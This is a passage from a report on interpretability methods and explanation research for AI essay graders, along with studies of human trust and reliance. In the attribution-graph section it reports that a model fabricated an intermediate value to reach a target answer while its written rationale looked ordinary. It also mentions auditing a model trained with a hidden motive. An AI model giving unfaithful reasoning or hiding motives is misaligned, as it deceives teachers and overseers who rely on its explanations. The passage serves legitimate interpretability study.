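The activations thus contained a good deal of information about the quality of the longer texts. But the models' own scores agreed only modestly with human scores (median correlation 0.41). The information also tended to fade in later layers. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a probe on the last layer did worse than guessing the average.

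A model can therefore hold information that has little influence on its output. The previous section described an essay grader whose mark depended on length. A probe could probably detect the length of a text from the activations of almost any language model, so a successful probe of the grader would not show that length affects the mark.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers have thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that developers have trained these tools on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

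h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Most of the z values are zero for any one activation. The computer learns the dictionary by minimising

average of ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ × Ω(z)

where D stands for all the directions together. The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation, and the second penalises using many directions at once.

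Researchers call each direction a feature. "Internal feature" is a clearer name, because "feature" can also mean an entry in a student's record, such as days absent. To label an internal feature, a person or a language model reads passages in which the feature is strongly active and looks for what they have in common.

People can often recognize what the passages that activate a feature inside a model have in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to pick the odd one out from sets of five passages, four of which activated the same feature. They succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their success rate was above 80% for a third of the 56 features they tested and below 30% for about one in seven. The model was very small, and the researchers judged the passages themselves.

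However, a clear pattern inside a model may not be something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. The copies could not produce sensible text. A language model then labelled the internal features and used the labels to predict which words would activate them. In many settings, especially with larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

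Even a random network can have internal features that are easy to label, because language has patterns of its own and the network passes some of them on. A feature that responds to a single word, for example, is easy to label whether or not the network has learned anything. Good labels alone therefore don't show that researchers have found part of a learned calculation. Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few.

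A label can also be too broad. Suppose an internal feature is active in ten passages that cite evidence, and a researcher labels it "cites evidence". It may still be inactive in many other passages that cite evidence. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by having a language model write new passages similar to those that had activated a feature. Of 1,347 features that scored very well for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know which passages were which, rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine originals, so the failures were not due to a poor match between the new passages and the originals.

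Only 6% of the easily labelled features failed this badly, but Tian and colleagues had first removed many features that were rare or that did not respond to shortened passages. They also found that larger dictionaries, which reproduce the model's activations more accurately, had less reliable features on average.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that researchers often need to separate four claims:

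- The autoencoder has recovered structure that is really there.
- The label of an internal feature correctly predicts when the feature is active.
- The model uses the feature in its own calculation.
- The feature is useful for some task, such as controlling the model.

A developer might be able to raise or lower marks by adjusting a feature labelled "cites evidence", even if the model never uses that feature when it grades normally. Changing marks this way therefore does not establish that the feature plays a part in normal grading.

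Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for controlling a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of making a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, while one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods.

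### Steering and patching

Researchers test whether an activation matters by changing it and observing the output. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs. In patching, they replace an activation with one that the model produced for a different text. For example, they could insert activations from the version with filler while the model grades the 600-word essay. If the mark rose from 68 towards 77, those activations would carry at least part of the filler's effect on the mark.

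*Inside the Scorer* used steering to test whether the criteria in a marking rubric work as separate controls on a model's score. The BESTEP rubric has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Not every criterion applies to every task.

The researchers took 26 high-scoring answers and had a language model write 104 damaged versions of them, each made worse on a single criterion. Two trained markers, working separately, identified the intended criterion in every case. The direction for grammar, for instance, is the average activation for the original answers minus the average for the versions with damaged grammar.

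In the emails and essays, most criteria had their own directions. The direction for grammar was almost unrelated to the one for relevance of the argument. In the short answers, the direction for grammar was nearly identical to the one for spelling and punctuation.

The researchers then took an answer with damaged grammar, for example, and added either the grammar direction or another criterion's direction as the model graded it. They measured the change in the expected score:

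expected score = Σ k × P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the model gives the score k. A model that gives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 has an expected score of 3.4.

For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. The direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect. But a mismatched direction raised the score almost as much as a matching one. The matching direction's advantage was 0.0074 points, about 2% of its effect. Among the four criteria that the researchers could measure reliably, the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of the ten comparisons they could make. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect.

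*Inside the Scorer* concludes that the models have one shared control with "five working handles" of different strength. Noise in the directions doesn't seem to explain this, because even among the most reliable quarter, the matching direction's advantage was only about 8%. When the researchers removed the component shared by all the directions, the rest no longer raised the score. The result also held for the seven models that agreed best with human markers.

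The study has limits that matter for schools. All 25 models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A commercial grader is usually a model with further training and may be much larger. The answers came from one test, and each direction was based on only 5 to 12 pairs of texts. Damage to one criterion sometimes affected another, as when a rewrite with bad spelling also lost its capital letters.

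The markers had given only overall scores, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had merged the criteria themselves or had copied a human habit that psychologists call the halo effect. Markers with this habit let their general impression of an essay affect how they judge each criterion.

Using one overall score also makes the steering result harder to interpret. A marker who judged grammar and vocabulary separately and added the two marks would give a higher total for better vocabulary, even if the essay's weakness was its grammar. The two directions could therefore have similar effects even in a model that judges the criteria separately. Steering a model that gives a separate mark for each criterion would be a clearer test.

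Changing a model's answer by altering its internals does not prove that the model normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which patching changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant pathway. Conversely, switching off a feature that the model uses may change nothing if another pathway carries the same information.

Researchers also often choose which internal features to change by finding those that are active when a behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this is a poor way to choose them. In one example, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

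Guo and colleagues chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests had similar results. They predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from probes were right in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions from gradients were right in 91% to 97%. Some of the probes' errors may occur because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the text. Gradients, like steering, require access to the model's internals.

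### Attribution graphs

Steering tests one direction at a time, whereas an attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to one output and how they influenced one another. *Circuit Tracing* explains how researchers make these graphs. They first build a replacement model by replacing parts of the original with features that people can label. They run it on a prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and delete the weak connections. Then they group features with related meanings by hand.

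In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million internal features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

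A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step, identifying Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

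In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer and was supposed to reach it by calculation. The graph indicated that the model instead worked backwards from the answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead there. A teacher who read only the model's written rationale would have seen an ordinary calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand the graph, plus time for follow-up tests. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling, which could shorten the work, but the groups and labels still need testing.

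### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has since tried to make activations readable without expert labelling. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy, V, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The second, R, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises the average of

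‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the first copy learns to write texts from which the second can recover the activation.

The texts can reveal something about the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In a separate test, an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

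But the texts also contain made-up claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four versions that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the texts were unsupported or contradicted by the passage the model was reading. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the text gave Kristopher Ellis and two other names. Even so, another language model could use the texts to answer questions about the passages, such as their topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. The texts therefore tend to get the theme right but the details wrong.

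When Lek and colleagues repeated the training, reconstruction improved but unsupported claims became more common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the training doesn't prevent this because it rewards a text for identifying the right activation, not for describing it correctly, much as a nickname can identify a person without being true of them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the two copies can develop a private code, in which a false phrase helps the second copy reconstruct the activation only because the two have trained together.

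These texts, like a model's rationales for its own grades, can be plausible without being faithful. But they come from the model's activations, and researchers can test them by steering. Anthropic itself advises reading them for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

### From a model's tendencies to one student's grade

A student who asks why her essay got 68 will rarely find the answer in this research. Probes and steering experiments mostly describe how a model behaves on average. *Inside the Scorer* gives her reason to doubt that a low vocabulary mark reflects vocabulary alone, but it doesn't identify what lowered her mark. An attribution graph concerns a single output, but the Dallas prompt was only nine words long, while her essay has 600. Even if a trace succeeded, she would receive a simplified diagram of internal features with uncertain labels, and would still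 need someone to judge whether the grade was fair.

Most schools could not commission such a study. A school that rents a closed model cannot see the model's activations, so it would have to rely on the vendor or on an auditor the vendor gives access to. Findings about an open model don't necessarily apply to the closed one that graded the essay.

A school that runs an open model on its own computers has the access needed to look inside it, and some schools already prefer such models because students' work stays on the premises. In May 2025, Anthropic released free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models (Anthropic, 2025). The school would still need someone who can interpret and test the results.

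For now, studying a model's internals is more useful for checking a grader than for explaining a grade. Suppose the rubric says length should not affect the grade. Researchers could compare the model's activations on pairs of essays with and without filler to find a direction that represents length. They could then add that direction while the model grades other essays, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. They should also add filler to the essays, in case steering changed the marks through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If marks rose in both tests, the school would have evidence that the grader responds to something it should ignore, and a reason to review all the grades, including those of students who had not complained.

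In this example, adding filler would be enough to expose the fault. Looking inside the model helps more when nobody knows what to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated texts from the model's activations, and these suggested that it had treated slight cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. An AI essay grader might similarly infer a student's first language without this showing in its comments. If researchers saw signs of this, they could change the cues in the essay and check whether the mark changed.

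Examining a grading model's internals can also test a vendor's claim that the model judges each criterion separately. According to *Inside the Scorer*, the makers of the Duolingo English Test avoid relying on such a claim. They let a language model's rating affect the total score only through the one part of writing ability the rating is meant to measure, because direct scoring by a neural network "cedes both control and verifiability".

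A study that finds no fault in a model is much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important parts of a model's calculation, so a vendor could not use a finding of no fault to show that its grader ignores length or a student's first language.

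## Do explanations help people trust AI when they should?

Schools and vendors often offer explanations hoping people will trust a system more, but more trust does harm if the system is often wrong. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how explanations affect people, but they have measured different things and often called them all trust.

### Three measures that can disagree

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system when they fill in a questionnaire. Acceptance is how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice was right, so researchers can measure it only if they know which advice was right.

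Suppose a teacher reviews an AI grader's pass-or-fail recommendations for 100 essays. Experienced markers have found that 80 of the recommendations are right and 20 are wrong, but the teacher does not know which. Here are invented results with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 64 |
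| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted | 68 | 80 |
| Correct decisions (right ones accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 72 | 68 |

With explanations, the teacher trusts the grader more and accepts 12 more recommendations. Eight of those are wrong and four are right, so she makes four fewer correct decisions overall. A vendor that surveyed her about her trust or counted the recommendations she accepted would still report a success.

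If she had made more correct decisions, that would not prove that the explanations were good either. A teacher who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading an essay would be right 80 times, more often than in either column. When a system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept its recommendations more often tends to make them more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out this problem in earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who used the AI with explanations were right 75% of the time, much more often than people working alone but less often than the AI alone.

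### Students and their grades

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested explanations on grades that counted towards a course certificate. A dispute in a university class had inspired the experiment. Students complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others, and the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. The promise calmed the students, but they became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades side by side.

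The experiment involved 103 learners in an online course who had each written an essay, graded it themselves, and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined the peer grades and adjusted them for harsh or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see only the final grade, the final grade and a paragraph about the adjustment, or the final grade, the paragraph, and every individual peer grade with how the algorithm had changed it. The learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted learners as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

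| What the learner saw | Trust when not disappointed | Trust when disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading less, unless they had read only an explanation of the procedure. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades may have confused learners or drawn their attention back to a result they thought unfair. Learners also said they understood the system less well when given the most detail than when given the middle amount.

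The six groups averaged only 17 people, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. The gap in the middle row closed partly because learners who were not disappointed trusted the grading less there than in the top row, although Kizilcec treats their trust as unchanged. The experiment also did not establish which grades were right. A learner with a wrong grade had good reason to distrust it, but a paragraph about correcting for harsh graders could have reassured that learner as easily as anyone else.

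Ten years later, *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test with 155 students in an introductory programming course. GPT-4 graded their plain-English descriptions of short pieces of code. Before starting, 81 students read that the grader judges an answer's overall meaning rather than looking for keywords, is about as accurate as human graders, and is occasionally wrong. They also saw, with each question, the grader's past accuracy on real student answers. The other 74 learned only that an AI would grade them.

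On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average and the others rated it at 0.59, but the informed students were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. The researchers had told them that the grader was accurate, so their higher rating may show little more than that they had read the text. The students also had little at stake, because the activity earned only a small amount of extra credit.

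Orgill and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues deliberately made an automatic grader give wrong results. When it marked a wrong answer as correct, students were less likely to notice the error and learned less. When it marked a correct answer as wrong, only some students learned less. This fits Kizilcec's view that people examine the available information mainly when a result disappoints them, since a grade that is too high gives students no reason to look for a mistake.

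Students may also rely on a system they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared answers from AI and from human experts. They trusted the experts more but turned to the AI more, because it was easy to reach and they did not fear its judgment. Eight students are too few to show how common this is, but easy access and less fear of judgment are plausible reasons why a trust questionnaire could fail to predict what students do.

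Adolescents' trust may have little to do with explanations. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) compared versions of a mathematics platform that differed in whether adolescents could steer its recommendations and see the effect. Most measures of trust did not differ significantly between the groups. More than a third of participants seemed to judge the platform by its design and usefulness, making comments such as "the website looked professional".

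Most of the evidence about teachers is what they say in interviews. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) valued quick first feedback from an AI grader, but only if it matched what they expected of their class. One likened the grader to a new teaching assistant and added, "I still review and make final grading decisions". Interviewees in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* described how they would choose between a teaching assistant's judgement and a model's. Their reasons for trusting the assistant included the assistant's understanding of motivation and knowledge of a student's history outside the system, which a better explanation would not give the model.

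### Does more trust lead to better decisions?

Across many fields, people tend to report more trust in AI systems that provide explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 4% of the differences in trust between people. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. The result therefore mainly concerns stated trust and does not show whether the people who trusted a system more were right to do so.

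Bansal and colleagues measured decisions instead. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to avoid the problem in the hotel study. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

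On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. The two together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance, but the explanations did not improve accuracy. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by experts did no better overall.

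The exception was the book reviews, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the AI because most people could easily see its mistakes on books.

Everyone who received advice in this experiment also saw the AI's confidence, so explanations might still have been better than advice alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared the two in a randomised experiment and found no evidence that explanations based on features, similar examples, or both together improved reliance.

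### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could try to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

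Some participants saw the AI's advice and its explanation at once. Others had to ask for the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with immediate advice and explanations, and 27% with the three delaying designs. Making people think first therefore prevented about half of the drop in accuracy.

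Delaying the AI's advice did not improve people's overall results compared with giving it immediately. Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with delayed advice, 56% with immediate advice, and 42% without AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with delayed advice and 72% with immediate advice. The delays led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. Delaying advice could still make sense in a school if wrongly accepting a cheating accusation does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

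Participants who said they trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong, like the teacher in the invented table. The delaying designs significantly helped people find both the right ingredient and the best replacement, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanations caused any of the errors or whether advice alone would have misled people just as badly.

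### Can people spot the mistakes of a clear model?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people avoid these problems when they can see how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the formula with its weights and others saw only its result. For the apartments in the main comparisons, everyone saw the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

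In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they did not follow the predictions more closely, although they would have been more accurate if they had.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

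The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people. When participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, those shown a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared.

A school could easily have a similar case. Suppose an exchange student's three months abroad appear in her record as absences, and the two-feature formula predicts a very high risk for her. A counsellor busy multiplying absences by 0.15 may not ask why there are so many. A plain warning that the record is unusual might help the counsellor more than the formula does.

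### The cost of checking

To account for these mixed results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the answer is right. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

Suppose an AI says a large maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Now suppose the AI says a film review is positive and highlights the praise in the opening sentences. The review may end by calling the film terrible, so she has to read all of it to check, which is as much work as judging the review without help.

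Fok and Weld looked at 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but explanations were not the reason, since people did as well with only the AI's advice and a confidence score.

The match is suspiciously close, since Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. One of their five successes is a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study among those without complementary performance, because the AI outperformed top players. Testing the account requires experiments that deliberately vary how much effort checking takes.

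Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did that with mazes. Their study is one of the five successes already counted, but it tests the cause more directly. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right 80% of the time, and in some conditions it highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

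In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the route, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had the route. In further experiments, explanations reduced mistakes more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so accepting wrong advice is partly a choice and not an unavoidable bias.

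A maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Newer work on other tasks fits the account but tests it less strictly. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, feature-based and example-based explanations gave people no quick way to confirm an answer and did not help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A language model's comment on an essay is this kind of explanation.

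*Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who checked factual claims with an AI's help and could also look at the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to turn to the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small, and trust accounted for about 7% of the differences in how often people used the explanations. Still, they suggest that people who already trust an AI may not check its claims even when they can.

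### Which school explanations can a teacher check?

The same teacher could check some explanations in seconds and others not at all.

| What the explanation says | How a teacher could check it | What the check would settle |
|---|---|---|
| "The second paragraph gives no source" | Read one paragraph | Whether this criticism is true, but not whether the whole mark is right |
| "The argument lacks depth" | Read and judge the whole essay | The mark, with as much work as grading without AI |
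| "Ten absences raised the risk to 0.52" | Look at the attendance register and redo the sum | Whether the data and arithmetic are right, but not whether the student will drop out |
| "These sentences look AI-written" | Nothing in the sentences themselves can confirm it | Nothing, unless the student has drafts or other evidence |

If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should help most with the facts behind a grade and least with predictions about a student's future. The third row also helps explain the apartment experiments. People who saw the formula could check how the model had reached its price, but they still did not know what the apartment was worth.

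Fok and Weld add that for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. But a developer who wants to know how the grader will treat the next thousand essays still needs a faithful explanation.

Appropriate reliance is hard to define for predictions. Suppose an early-warning system predicts that two students with identical records will drop out, and only one does. By the usual definition, the counsellor should have accepted the correct prediction and rejected the wrong one, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. To do that, a counsellor needs to know how often the system and the staff have been right about similar students, and an explanation of one score seldom includes this.

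### What students, teachers and administrators need

In most of these decision experiments, people receive advice and then decide, as a teacher or counsellor would. Teachers see many cases, so they can notice patterns of error, and they know things about students that are not in the data. But they lack time. If a teacher has 120 essays and each explanation takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes four hours. Teachers also have to answer for their decisions. *Explainable AI in Education* (Bortolaso, 2025) summarises a report recommending that educators be able to justify their use of AI to students, parents and colleagues.

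A student can only accept a grade or appeal it. Appropriate reliance would mean appealing wrong grades and accepting correct ones. But she usually sees only her own case and has an interest in the outcome. If disappointed students check their grades and satisfied ones don't, students will report marks that are too low far more often than marks that are too high.

Administrators decide whether to buy a system, what staff may use it for, and where to set the threshold. An explanation of Lena's score of 0.80 would barely help them make those decisions. They need to know the system's error rates across many students, both overall and for different groups, and how often staff overrule it.

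*Designing Understandable and Fair AI for Learning* (2026) divides these needs in a similar way. It recommends simple analogies and encouragement for students, information about patterns of error for teachers, and dashboards with equity measures for administrators. These recommendations are a proposal for designers. The paper's small study asked 17 people about sample conversations with an AI tutor and did not test the tutor in a classroom. *Building Student Trust in AI-Assisted Academic Decisions* (2026) adds that students from different cultures may disagree about whether an institution owes them reasons. It bases this on research on organisations and has no data from students.

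### What nobody has tested on students

*Designing Understandable and Fair AI for Learning* reports that much of the research on explanations in education is short-term or done in laboratories, and evidence from long-term use in real classrooms is lacking. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Education*, Altukhi and Pradhan (2026) reviewed 35 articles and found 95 reported challenges, five reported advances and no standard way of using explanations in schools.

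The experiments that measured appropriate reliance paid adults a few dollars to judge apartments, meals, reviews and mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards made people more careful, so a student whose university place depends on a grade might examine an explanation more closely than these participants did, though a tired teacher with a pile of essays might examine it less closely. Kizilcec studied real students, as did Orgill and colleagues, but both studies asked about attitudes and did not test whether students could tell right grades from wrong ones.

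A university could test whether explanations help students recognise wrong grades by randomly varying the explanations they receive with real coursework marked by AI. A second marker would regrade every essay without seeing the AI's mark, and the university would correct any errors before the grades became final. Researchers would then count how many of the wrong grades students had challenged, and how many of the right ones. If an explanation reduced both numbers equally, it would have discouraged challenges without making students better at recognising mistakes.

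## Can a decision be verified without an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, but they had good evidence that it did, and few people would say they should have waited to learn the mechanism. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, several authors have applied similar reasoning to AI in medicine. Those authors suggest that making a system more explainable is likely to make it less accurate, so putting explainability first may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable systems against this charge.

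A plausible explanation can also do harm if people rely on it instead of running a test. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

By the same argument, school staff could rely on an AI grader with a long record of giving the right marks, even if nobody can explain them. But Getting Smart's *A Hint is Not a Diploma* points out that evidence for using software to give practice hints does not automatically support using it to decide who graduates.

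### Are human markers any easier to explain?

A marker who gives an essay 68 can point to its strengths and weaknesses, but probably can't say why they add up to 68 rather than 66. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to a standard people do not meet. Human decisions often depend on hunches and first impressions. People are frequently mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

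Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation. They think an explanation should give the kind of reasons people give one another, such as which factor counted most, and need not describe a model's internal workings. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

Three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to people wrongly believing they understand how others decide.

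Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. A school could accept the first premise and reject the second, because it might have reason to want more transparency from both AI and people. Exam boards already act on this view when they train human markers together and check their work.

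In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a higher standard for algorithms. They argue that explaining a decision by its reasons can hide a design fault. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Explained by its reasons, the aircraft's stability software pushed the nose down because it "believed" the plane was going up. This leaves out the design fault. The software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Software is easier to inspect and change than a brain, so they hold that we are more responsible for what it does.

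They also argue that some models have no reasons that anyone could state. A neural network that recognises dogs may depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human idea. People can then describe only the network's design, not what it "believes" about a picture.

Neither argument shows that a well-tested system is unreliable. Engineers could have exposed the Boeing fault by simulating a broken sensor, without explaining any particular flight. But to think of that test, they would have had to know that the system relied on a single sensor, and they needed to understand the design to repair the fault.

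### What does a good record tell one student?

If an AI grader correctly marks 98% of the essays in an accuracy test, a student whose essay resembles them can infer only that her own mark is probably right. The same is true of a human marker, but a school usually has several, who make different mistakes. If one model marks every essay and misjudges an unusual style, it will probably misjudge every student who writes that way.

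An average can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Written by the student (900) | 18 | 882 |

The detector classifies 962 of the 1,000 essays correctly, or 96.2%. But 18 of the 98 essays it flags, about 18%, are honest. A professor who reads that the detector flags only 2% of honest essays could easily conclude that there is a 98% chance that a flagged student cheated.

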